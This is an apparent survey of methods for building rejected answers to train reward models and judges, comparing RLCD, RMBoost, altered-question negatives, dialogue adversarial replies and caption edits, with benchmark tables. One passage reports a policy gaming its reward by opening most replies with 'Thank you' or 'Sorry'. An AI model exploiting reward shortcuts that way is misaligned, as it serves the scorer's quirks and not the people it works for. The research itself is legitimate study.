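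The label is credible because the model only has to write an answer that is worse than an existing one in particular respects, whereas a judge has to weigh all the qualities against one another. The definitions were essential to the gain in accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A small reward model trained only on the original pairs scored 63.7%. Adding RMBoost pairs raised this to 68.0%, but accuracy fell back to 63.7% when Shen and colleagues replaced the definitions with a plain request for a good or bad response.

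The researchers compared RMBoost with RLCD and AI labelling, using Google's PaLM 2-L to produce all the synthetic pairs. Their version of RLCD was stronger than the original because its prompts spelled out the same qualities as RMBoost's. The next table shows the average accuracy of three small reward models on test pairs from the original datasets. UltraFeedback covers general requests, and the summaries are of Reddit posts.

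| Training pairs | Wikipedia questions | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 67.2 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| AI labelling only | 57.8 | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| RLCD only | 60.8 | 77.1 | 70.7 |
| RMBoost only | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Original + AI labelling | 63.5 | 84.9 | 74.6 |
| Original + RLCD | 67.1 | 92.1 | 76.7 |
| Original + RMBoost | 70.4 | 92.7 | 77.6 |

Shen and colleagues added synthetic pairs to the original pairs in nine combinations of model and dataset. RMBoost pairs improved the reward model in all nine, while AI-labelled pairs made it worse in all nine. West-of-N, which uses an existing reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers, came between AI labelling and RLCD on average. These results support model-written negatives more strongly than the LLaMA results do, because PaLM 2-L was a capable judge for its time.

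The case for RMBoost over RLCD is weaker. With synthetic pairs alone, RMBoost scored higher in four of the nine comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. In the mixtures, it scored higher in eight and the same in one, with an average lead of 1.6 points. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from only 256 test pairs. If so, a one-point gap amounts to two or three pairs, and the consistency across the mixtures is better evidence than the size of any single gap. RMBoost also used about 30% more tokens.

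Synthetic pairs alone did not match the original ones in any of these tests. The best synthetic-only result in the table is about five points below the result with the original data, and using seven synthetic pairs for every original pair lowered accuracy in one trial. A larger reward model, Mistral-7B, gained at most about half a point from the added pairs.

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RMBoost should distort the training data less than RLCD. If an instruction to write badly makes an answer five times as likely as usual, that answer gets five times its normal weight in training. In RLCD, the weight of a pair is the product of two such factors, one for each answer. RMBoost has a factor only for the second answer, because Shen and colleagues treat the first as an ordinary answer from the model. When they measured the weights, the median for RMBoost was closer to 1,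 as the theory predicts. However, their derivation cancels the term for the probability that a label is correct, so it doesn't account for wrong labels. The term remains in their analysis of AI labelling and makes that method look badly distorted, so the comparison is unfair to it.

### A good answer to a different question

A model can produce a worse answer while trying to write a good one. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) show a model a question and a good answer, and ask it for a modified question that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical". The model then writes the best answer it can to the modified question, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original one. For example, the model might change "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" to "Why does pasta take longer to cook on a mountain?" A good answer to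 the second question would explain that cooler water cooks food more slowly, but might never explain why the water is cooler.

The rejected answer is labelled worse because it was written for a different question, so the method doesn't depend on the model making deliberate mistakes. The answer is fluent and well organised, and every sentence in it may be true. In this respect it resembles a random negative, but it is written to be as close to the right topic as possible.

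Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads two answers, writes a comparison and names a winner. Their results are therefore not for a reward model that gives a single score. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from real chatbot conversations. For each pair, the current judge wrote 15 comparisons, and they kept one that named the intended winner as a training example. If none did, they dropped the pair. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the examples and repeated the process with the improved judge. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

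| Judge | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human-labelled pairs, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The synthetic pairs beat about 10,000 human-labelled pairs overall, but not on reasoning, even though they came from reasoning questions. The largest gain was on hard chat, which resembles the training data because it includes answers to slightly altered prompts. Gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out human ratings from HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

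Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer to the original question. With the same reasoning questions and otherwise the same training, this gave 80.7% on RewardBench, against 83.8% for altered questions. The untrained judge scored 75.4%, so the direct request produced more than half of the gain that altered questions did. Some or all of the remaining three-point difference could come from the benchmark's own use of altered prompts, but they report only the overall score for the direct request, which isn't enough to tell.

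### When the model fails to write a worse answer

All these methods produce some false negatives. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection to RLCD, arguing that models understand instructions imperfectly and that sampling is partly random. Its proposed method uses contrasting prompts again to have the model score its own answers.

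Random errors in the labels are less damaging than they sound, because they shrink the gap between the two answers' scores without reversing it, as long as most labels are correct. The best gap is log [η / (1 − η)], as for edits, where η is now the share of correct labels. It is about 1.0 when 74% of the labels are correct and 0.2 when 54% are, though other influences on the score can easily hide a gap of 0.2. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the reward model will learn the pattern.

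The usual remedy is to filter the pairs with a judge, and the results are mixed. In RMBoost, the judge disagreed with the intended order in about 25% of pairs, compared with less than 5% for RLCD, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that RMBoost reduces label errors. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to RLCD changing one quality at a time, although their own RLCD prompts list several. More likely, a bad answer ends up closer in quality to the good one when the model can see the good one as it writes, so both the writer and the judge make more mistakes. Without the filter, RMBoost scored between zero and 1.2 points lower on the three datasets, so many of the discarded pairs were probably correct or at least harmless.

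The filter of Wang and colleagues is much more lenient than it looks, because it keeps a pair if the judge names the intended winner even once in 15 attempts. A judge that found the two answers equal and picked at random would let almost every pair through, and one that named the intended winner only 10% of the time would still let 79% through. One of their published training examples asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35% with the same working, but the accepted comparison prefers the one that says "percentage difference" to the one that says "percentage calculation". Training on this example teaches the judge to invent a reason for preferring one of two equally good answers.

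A stricter judge would catch more of these cases, but it would also bring back the errors the developer wanted to avoid by setting the label in advance. It would remove close pairs along with mislabeled ones, because the judge's verdict most often differs from the label on close pairs.

### Errors that no policy would make

A model told to write badly may overdo it. For general requests, Shen and colleagues used an RLCD prompt that told the model to write "one bad response that a good LLM will not generate". A reward model is supposed to score answers from good language models, so such failures are the least relevant kind. The judge agreed with more than 95% of the RLCD pairs, which is consistent with the model overdoing it.

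Each of the other methods addresses this objection differently. Altering the question lets the model write normally. RMBoost shows the model the good answer and has it write one that is worse in only a few qualities. ALMoST takes its rejected answers from models' attempts at good ones, so the mistakes are natural, but they are a 7B model's mistakes and may be too crude for training a policy that no longer makes them. The accuracy results only weakly support the objection. RLCD's blatantly bad answers did about as well as RMBoost's when each was the only training data, and directly requested bad answers still improved Wang and colleagues' judge by more than five points.

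### Learning who wrote the answer

ALMoST is the method most open to the objection that the reward model learns to recognise the author. Its top-ranked answers come from the largest model, with prompts that encourage long, formatted replies. A reward model could rank many of the pairs by recognising that style, just as a preference for human captions over a model's can become a preference for human writing.

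RLCD avoids differences between writers by having one model write both answers under nearly identical prompts, but the instruction can still have side effects. In early trials, Yang and colleagues mentioned politeness in their prompts, and the policy soon learned to raise its reward by beginning most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They then removed many of those mentions. After training on the 7B pairs for helpfulness, the policy's replies averaged 118 tokens, compared with 79 before training and 35 for the policy trained with AI labelling. Human raters preferred the longer replies, so they may well have been more helpful, but the reward model could also have learned to treat short replies as unhelpful.

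Having the model answer an altered question, and using that as the rejected answer, handles this problem better than requesting a bad answer, because the model is asked for a good answer both times. With RMBoost, the model can be asked for a better second answer as often as a worse one, so that traces of rewriting appear equally often in chosen and rejected answers. Crome balances these traces in the same way.

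Dou and colleagues reject the premise of the objection and deliberately train a reward model to recognise which policy wrote an answer, a method they call POLAR (policy discriminative learning). They report that small POLAR models have higher preference accuracy than much larger reward models on several tasks, and that performance improves with scale along a power law. One clear advantage over all the methods above is that a developer who samples the answers always knows which policy wrote them, so the labels don't depend on a judge confirming them or a model managing to write a worse answer.

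But the label identifies the policy rather than the better answer, so the score also rewards any faults of the target policy. A developer who trains on RLCD or ALMoST pairs is not trying to match a target policy. If the reward model learns authorship from those pairs, it learns to prefer whichever model or prompt supplied the chosen answers.

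## The three kinds compared in the same experiments

Each kind of negative has raised accuracy in experiments by researchers who favour it. Those experiments used different starting models, data and tests, so comparing their scores can't show which kind improves a reward model most. A direct comparison would change only the negatives. For text, the closest experiments are from chatbot research between 2020 and 2022, which used models far smaller than today's reward models. The most detailed recent comparison, by Li and colleagues, uses image descriptions.

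### Chatbot replies, 2020 to 2022

Many chatbots of that period picked their replies from a list. A scorer rated how well each candidate reply fit the conversation, and the chatbot sent the one that scored highest. This is best-of-N selection, except that the score measures only fit with the conversation. Developers usually trained the scorer to rate the true reply above random replies from other conversations.

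Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, showed the weakness of that training. They had annotators write adversarial replies to 11,429 short conversations. These replies reuse words from the conversation but don't answer it. In one conversation a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute, and an adversarial reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Two more annotators checked each reply. A scorer pretrained on 727 million Reddit conversations separated valid replies from random ones 88% of the time, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the adversarial ones.

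*Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) proposes automatic substitutes for human-written negatives, which are expensive. The mask-and-fill method blanks out at least two stretches of a sentence, and a small language model fills the gaps as if the sentence belonged to another conversation. For example, a reply about a pleasant hotel stay can become praise for "the marriage". The original sentence may be the chosen answer, an earlier line of the conversation or a reply found by keyword search, so only some of these negatives are edits of the chosen answer. The keyword-guided method produces model-written negatives by giving the language model a few keywords from the right conversation and the text of a wrong one, from which it writes a new reply.

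The comparison also included negatives made by simple rules that swap names, numbers and pronouns or negate a sentence. Every scorer trained on five random negatives per conversation plus five of the kind under test. The table gives results for scorers built on BERT, a 2018 language model. Accuracy is the percentage of replies the scorer correctly labelled valid or invalid. The last column gives the rank correlation between the scorer's scores and 1,500 human ratings, mostly of replies by real chatbots.

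| Negatives added to the random ones | Accuracy, random replies | Accuracy, adversarial replies | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.31 |
| Rule-based word edits | 88.6 | 77.2 | 0.39 |
| Mask-and-fill | 88.3 | 87.5 | 0.36 |
| Keyword-guided | 89.3 | 87.0 | 0.40 |
| Human-written | 88.0 | 91.2 | 0.37 |

On adversarial replies, the word rules did no better than extra random negatives, while mask-and-fill gained almost ten points. On the ratings, the word rules beat both mask-and-fill and the human-written negatives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real chatbots often contradict themselves or get facts wrong, mistakes that the word rules imitate but the adversarial test set rarely contains. If so, the best kind of negative depends on which mistakes appear in the replies being scored, and one test set can't establish a general ranking.

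The human-written negatives have an advantage on the adversarial test that is unrelated to their quality, because the same group of annotators wrote both the negatives and the test. A scorer could also do fairly well just by preferring the shorter reply, since the adversarial replies in the dataset average 13.8 words and the valid ones average 10.1.

### GPT-3 as the writer of bad replies

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, used GPT-3, a much larger language model, to write the replies. They gave it two example conversations with five human-written adversarial replies each, then a new conversation, and asked for five "irrelevant responses" containing keywords from that conversation. When they asked for "negative" responses instead, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative ones. The replies cost about three cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of the price of human-written ones.

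Each scorer was trained to pick the valid reply from eleven candidates, which included five random negatives and five negatives from the method under test. At test time there were six candidates, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. The table shows how often BERT and ELECTRA, a similar model from 2020, gave the valid reply the highest score.

| Negatives added to the random ones | BERT, random test | BERT, adversarial test | ELECTRA, random test | ELECTRA, adversarial test |
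|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 86.5 | 67.4 | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| Replies found by keyword search | 84.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Mask-and-fill | 86.9 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Keyword-guided | 86.4 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
| Human-written | 87.0 | 95.4 | 89.6 | 96.7 |

GPT-3's replies closed most of the gap to human-written ones on the adversarial test, but gave little or no benefit on the random test. However, GPT-3 had seen examples in the style of the adversarial test. When Lee and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt in a separate set of runs, the adversarial score fell from 92.8% to 84.1%, about the level of mask-and-fill. They attribute the drop to false negatives, which GPT-3 wrote more often without examples. The score may also have fallen because the replies no longer resembled those in the test. The lengths of GPT-3's replies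 correlated with those of its examples (0.34), so it may have copied the length shortcut too.

A second dataset, PersonaChat, gives a fairer test because its adversarial replies are lines copied from earlier in the same conversation. The scorer trained on GPT-3's replies was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for keyword search and 31.6% for random negatives alone. On random replies, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.4%. The benefit of model-written negatives therefore did not come only from their resemblance to the test replies. Lee and colleagues did not include mask-and-fill in this comparison.

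They also asked people to classify 500 replies from each source as hard, random (easy to dismiss) or false negatives.

| Source | Hard | Random | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-fill | 41.0% | 56.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 52.2% | 43.6% | 4.2% |
| Human writers | 51.2% | 47.4% | 1.4% |

GPT-3 produced as many hard negatives as people did, but three times as many false negatives, which are answers meant to be irrelevant that actually fit the conversation. In one published example, a speaker asks how to prepare for a job interview, and GPT-3's supposedly irrelevant answers include "To be honest man, I don't know what to say," a reply many people would give.

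These results apply only partly to reward models. Judging whether a chat reply fits is a cruder task than judging whether a long answer is accurate and helpful, and BERT encodes much less knowledge than the models developers now start from. Every scorer's training also included random negatives, so the experiments measure what edited and model-written replies add to random ones, not how well either works alone.

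### A frozen model that reads images

Li and colleagues train only a linear head on a frozen model from Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. The head receives the model's internal states, averaged over all the tokens of a response. In the version with 2 billion parameters, the states come from the fourth layer below the top, because middle layers gave better results than the last one. They chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, one of their test sets, so results on their other test sets are more reliable evidence.

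The chosen responses are detailed captions that people wrote for web images. The string edits that produce the rejected ones build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on a single processor core. The set of 15,000 pairs behind most of their comparisons has this mixture:

| Rejected caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, number, size or position word replaced | 50% | 1.00 |
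| Every such word replaced | 15% | 1.00 |
| End replaced with the end of another caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Sentences reordered, about 30% of them dropped | 10% | 0.69 |
| Caption of another image | 8% | 1.10 |

Their standard recipe therefore uses mostly edited negatives and a few random ones. They test the result on two benchmarks. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 published pairs of answers to questions about images, in categories that include correctness, knowledge, mathematics and safety. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, 749 of them about hallucination, where an answer describes something the image does not show.

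### Captions of other images against edits

In early runs, Li and colleagues trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model instead of only a head. When the only negatives were captions of other images, the model ordered 99% of pairs of that kind correctly but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. With a mixture of edits to the same image's caption, it scored 58.2%. The untrained model scored 56.3% when they used the probability it gave each response as the score.

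The model learned almost nothing useful from random negatives, but a gap of 0.4 points between two different ways of scoring is too little to show that they were worse than no training. The edits' lead over random negatives is also less certain than it looks. On the benchmark's safety category, the model trained with random negatives (captions from other images) scored 22.4% and the one trained on edits scored 45.1%, both below chance. Li and colleagues call this category a length artifact, since heads trained on the same kind of edits score 99.8% on it with one size of Qwen3-VL and 18.7% with another. Their published scores imply that safety makes up about 11% of the benchmark, so the 22.7-point difference there adds about 2.4 points to the overall score, which is the edits' entire lead.

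A parallel experiment with generated images is more convincing because an image has no length in words. The response is a picture, and the edit applies to the prompt. An image generator draws a picture from each version of the prompt, original and edited, using the same random seed, so a black motorcycle in the chosen picture may be purple in the rejected one. The researchers then tested the heads on 1,000 pairs of generated images.

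| Rejected image | Agreement with the benchmark's labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Drawn from an unrelated prompt | 52.7 |
| Drawn from an edited prompt | 56.0 |
| Both kinds | 56.2 |

Always choosing the more common label would score 53.2%, so unrelated images again taught the model nothing, and adding them to the edits made no real difference. The edits' advantage is small, at 33 pairs in 1,000, but it is consistent with the theory that unrelated negatives teach topic and edits teach something about correctness.

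Fan and colleagues got better results with random continuations, perhaps because these often came from the same document as the true continuation, whereas captions of two random photographs rarely share a subject.

### One edit or fourteen

If edits work by changing facts, changing more facts might work better. Li and colleagues made three versions of each of 21,521 captions, replacing one editable word or phrase, three of them, or all of them (13.6 on average). They then trained a separate head on each version.

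| Edits per caption | Own held-out pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 67.3 | 70.9 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 |
| All | 99.6 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 54.7 |

The training task became much easier, but the overall scores hardly changed, probably because the head is linear. Replacing a second and third word mostly pushes the average difference between chosen and rejected captions further in the same direction, and a ranking depends only on the direction of the weights. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why no change to their training procedure moved the benchmark score by more than 1.4 points. Heavy editing may reduce accuracy on the questions in the last column, where it fell from 63.0% to 54.7%, but that is a difference of only 15 questions out of 181.

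Heads trained only on word replacements scored about three points higher on VL-RewardBench than heads trained on the full mixture, and matched them on Multimodal RewardBench. The mixture also includes random captions and edits that change the length, and either could explain the gap on VL-RewardBench.

### Edits against judged pairs

A developer who can get judged pairs needs to know whether edited pairs are better. Li and colleagues compared 15,000 edited pairs with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset in which an AI system judged answers about images. All four runs below use the 2-billion-parameter model. The Multimodal RewardBench scores exclude safety and simple visual questions. The last column excludes 326 VL-RewardBench questions that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

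| Training pairs | Trained part | Response tokens | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | Head | 6.4 million | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Mixed edits | Head | 6.1 million | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Head | 2.6 million | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Whole model | 2.6 million | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

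With a frozen model, edits beat judged pairs by 3 to 4 points in the five categories and by 2 to 5 points on VL-RewardBench. Over all of Multimodal RewardBench the lead is about 10 points, but roughly 8 of those come from the two categories the table omits, including the safety category that tracks length. The result also held on the 4-billion-parameter model, where the standard recipe scored 63.3% in the five categories and RLAIF-V scored 59.8%.

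Training the whole model changes the order. The judged pairs gain 7 points in the five categories and overtake the edits, and on the questions without overlap they come within 2 points of the edits. A head trained on RLAIF-V could correctly rank only 55.1% of held-out pairs from the same dataset, which suggests that the difference between good and bad answers there, unlike a changed colour word, is hard to detect from the frozen model's features.

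The table has no run that trains the whole model on the same 15,000 edited pairs, and that run would matter most to a developer who has the resources for full training. The early series trained the whole model on edits, but under different conditions, so its 58.2% can't substitute for the missing result.

The datasets have the same number of pairs but not the same number of tokens. Captions are long, so the edited pairs contain about 2.4 times as many tokens as the judged ones. The extra tokens may not help, since a caption with one changed word repeats nearly everything in the original, but the edited pairs' lead could be smaller in a comparison at equal tokens. Each result comes from a single training run. The choice of layer may also favor edits, since the researchers probably made it using heads trained on edited captions.

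*OS-Oracle* (2025) reports a similar comparison for critic models that judge actions on a computer screen, such as clicks. It pairs 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 synthetic wrong ones or 50,000 that a GPT model had labelled wrong. Training on the synthetic negatives produced a clearly better critic, while training on the GPT-labelled ones left the critic worse than the baseline. *OS-Oracle* attributes this to noisy labels. Synthetic negatives help most where the judge is unreliable, which also fits the results of Yang and colleagues with their weak LLaMA judge.

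### Human captions against a model's captions

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on captions written by the policy itself, a Qwen3-VL model, to see what happens when a pair includes model-written text.

| Chosen caption | Rejected caption | Multimodal RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | The policy's caption of the same image | 36.0 |
| The policy's caption | An edited copy of it | 68.9 |

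The head scored 36%, well below chance, so it had learned a pattern that usually disagreed with the benchmark's labels. Li and colleagues conclude that it learned to tell human authors from models. Models wrote both answers on the benchmark, and the answer that looked more human was usually marked worse.

This result is not enough to judge model-written negatives in general, because authorship was the only difference present in every pair. The policy was not meant to write bad captions, and some of them may have been better than the human ones. When one model writes both answers, as in RLCD, the reward model cannot use human authorship to tell them apart.

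When the same policy supplied both captions, the head reached 68.9%, about as well as with edits of human captions (68.2%), which confirms that using a model's text does no harm in itself. But the rejected caption was still an edited negative, so this result doesn't show that model-written negatives work. Settling that would take a run in which the policy writes one good caption and one deliberately bad one, and that run is missing.

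In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in text search and a way around it. They trained search models to score a relevant passage above irrelevant ones. Mined negatives are real passages that a keyword search ranks highly although they don't answer the query. Generated negatives come from a language model. The scores measure the quality of the top ten results, out of 100, on four datasets.

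| Negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Both, with the corrected method | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

When all the negatives are generated and all the relevant passages are real, a model can tell them apart by detecting machine text, which doesn't help it search a collection of real passages. When Zhang and colleagues mixed generated negatives with mined ones, the two kinds at first had about equal weight in training. By the end, the weight of the generated negatives had fallen more than a thousandfold because the model had learned to recognise them.

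The corrected method has the language model work out why a passage answers the query, then write one that fails a single requirement, such as having the right person or date. It also adds a training penalty to reduce how much scores depend on where a passage came from. With both changes, generated negatives worked better than mined ones on all four datasets. Developers can therefore correct the problem of scores depending on authorship, at least in search.

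### The missing experiment on text

No published study appears to train a reward model on all three kinds of rejected text with the same starting model and budget. The dialogue experiments come closest, but their scorers measure only whether a reply fits the conversation. Srivastava and colleagues compared edits with borrowed responses under equal conditions, and Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of model-written pairs, but the results can't be combined because the two experiments used different models and data.

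*RankGen* (2022) is another partial precedent. It trains a model to score continuations of a text, using three sources of negatives: the other continuations in the batch, passages from the same document, and continuations written by a language model. None of these is an edited copy of the true continuation.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids choosing among the three kinds of negatives for reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. It argues that steps from other problems are too easy, that edits leave artifacts, and that model-written errors need extra generation and checking. Its negatives are later steps from the same solution, which may be correct in themselves but are placed too early. This expanded about 26,000 labelled pairs to roughly 220,000 without changing the author or damaging the text. The method needs answers with ordered steps, so it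 wouldn't transfer easily to short factual answers.

A clean experiment would use the same prompts and chosen answers and change only the rejected ones. The same language model should write all the chosen and model-written answers, and the random negatives should be its answers to other prompts, so that the reward model can't tell chosen from rejected answers by who wrote them. Li and colleagues' results suggest running the comparison twice, once training only a head and once training the whole model, because judged pairs overtook edits only when the whole model was trained. They also suggest matching the number of tokens as well as the number of pairs. Repeating each run several times would show whether a lead of two or three points is due to chance.

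The test answers need to be chosen as carefully as the training pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark for reward models that judge how an AI agent carries out a task. Its rejected examples come from three sources: natural mistakes by various models, faults introduced by rules, and small edits to high-scoring attempts. A similar benchmark for ordinary answers, with a separate score for each source, could show whether training a reward model on edits makes it better at judging answers or only at spotting edits.

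## How hard a rejected answer should be

A reward model can quickly learn to reject an off-topic answer, but even after a long training run it may miss one wrong word in a good explanation. Some researchers therefore prefer hard negatives, arguing that the model soon stops learning from easy ones. Others reply that the closer a rejected answer is to the chosen one, the more likely the label is to be wrong. Both arguments follow from the training loss, which can be used to weigh them against each other.

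### Pair weights and wrong labels

A pair's weight in the update is σ(−margin), where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at 5, so one pair at 0 counts as much as about 75 pairs at 5. Pairs whose rejected answer is unrelated text can reach wide margins quickly, which may be why Fan and colleagues' gains nearly vanished when their batches held few neighbouring passages.

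If a share ε of the pairs are false negatives, treated as pairs in reverse order, the formula for edited pairs gives a best margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). That is 2.9 with 5% wrong labels and 0.4 with 40%. Correct labels widen the margin and wrong ones narrow it, so the average pull on the margin is

(1 − ε)σ(−margin) − εσ(margin) = σ(−margin) − ε.

A group of pairs widens the margin only while its weight exceeds its error rate.

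| Pairs | Current margin | Wrong labels | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0% | 0.007 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5% | 0.07 |
| Moderate, noisy | 2 | 20% | −0.08 |
| Hard | 0 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Hard, noisy | 0 | 40% | 0.10 |

Even with 40% of their labels wrong, the hard pairs affect training about 15 times as strongly as the correctly labelled easy ones. This estimate overstates the advantage of hard negatives because it assumes that the errors are random, with no pattern the reward model could learn.

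The way developers find hard pairs can also raise the error rate. A common method is to keep the pairs that the current reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their edits. As the reward model improves, this filter collects more label errors relative to hard negatives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and the reward model identifies the better answer 90% of the time, whatever the label. It disagrees with 95 of the correct labels and 45 of the wrong ones, so 32% of the pairs it "gets wrong" are mislabelled. At 98% accuracy, it disagrees with 19 of the correct labels and 49 of the wrong ones, and the mislabelled share rises to 72%.

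### Subtle errors and misleading style in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a one-word error that a reward model could barely detect. The model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. With "entanglement" in place of "superposition", the sentence scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the correct sentence has only a 46% chance of being preferred to it.

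For the chat part of the benchmark, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers. Annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the error was present, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. At most 183 of 519 prompts survived, which suggests that subtle negatives need a lot of checking. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used automatic checks to pick one correct and one incorrect.

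Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard ones. The table gives accuracy for the best model of 2024 and for several later results. The Skywork-Reward-V2 figures come from *Open Rubric System* (2026) and the Gemma figures from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

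| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, older Skywork pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| The same, after debiasing | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

The errors are meant to be the same at all three levels, so the 2024 model's 42-point drop from Easy to Hard comes mainly from style. A rejected answer can be hard because its error is subtle or because a shortcut such as style misleads the model, and training on one kind of difficulty may not help with the other. The Normal column is the better measure of how well a model detects subtle errors.

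The best reward models have since improved greatly on this test. In mid-2026, *Skill-RM* still listed the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 92.8%, slightly above the 91.5% scored by its own judge, which was built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. But the Gemma model, trained on an older preference dataset, scored below chance on Hard comparisons until its developers corrected for bias.

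*Skywork-Reward-V2* started from that older dataset and combined hard pairs with controls on the labels. In each of eight rounds, the developers ran the current reward model on pairs that people had checked, then searched a large unchecked pool for similar pairs. They retrieved up to eight for every pair the model got wrong. If the model ordered a pair correctly and gave that order probability p, they retrieved up to 8(1 − p), rounded up. Since 1 − p equals σ(−margin), this collects new data roughly in proportion to the weights in the loss. A group of strong language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

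The results are consistent with hard pairs helping when someone checks the labels, but they don't isolate that effect because the final training set also grew to 26 million pairs. The starting model matters too, since the Llama and Qwen versions differ by 16 points on Hard comparisons.

### Near misses by AI agents

Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tests reward models on longer and less familiar material. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two records of an AI agent working on the same task, including its messages, its calls to tools such as a calculator, and the results. The records come from three sources:

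- **Natural runs (70%).** Several language models attempt the same task with different prompts and settings, and some of them fail.
- **Small edits (22%).** A language model takes a high-scoring record and introduces one flaw into the text the user sees, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged.
- **Rule-based damage (8%).** A program drops a budget limit, changes a number, swaps in a similar name or makes the agent repeat a failed call.

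The developers discarded damaged records if the change altered the user's request or left an obvious trace in length or format. A panel of language models then scored every record from 1 to 5. If the panel disagreed widely or two candidates tied, a further review settled the case or removed it. Finally, a separate judging pass compared the two records in each pair, and the developers kept only the pairs where it confirmed the label.

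Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but kappa compares the two annotators with each other, so it doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

Whether a near miss is worse than the chosen answer can be debatable, and many people would call one published example a tie. In it, a user asks about a storm, but the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. In both the chosen and rejected records, the agent admits that it has no weather tool but wrongly offers to check the weather with other tools. The rejected record adds only a question about which weather website the user prefers, which the judge considered more misleading.

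The next table gives accuracy for three reward models that produce a single score and two language models that compare the records directly.

| Evaluator | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusals | Irrelevant or missing tools | Average of all seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
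| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 65.1 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
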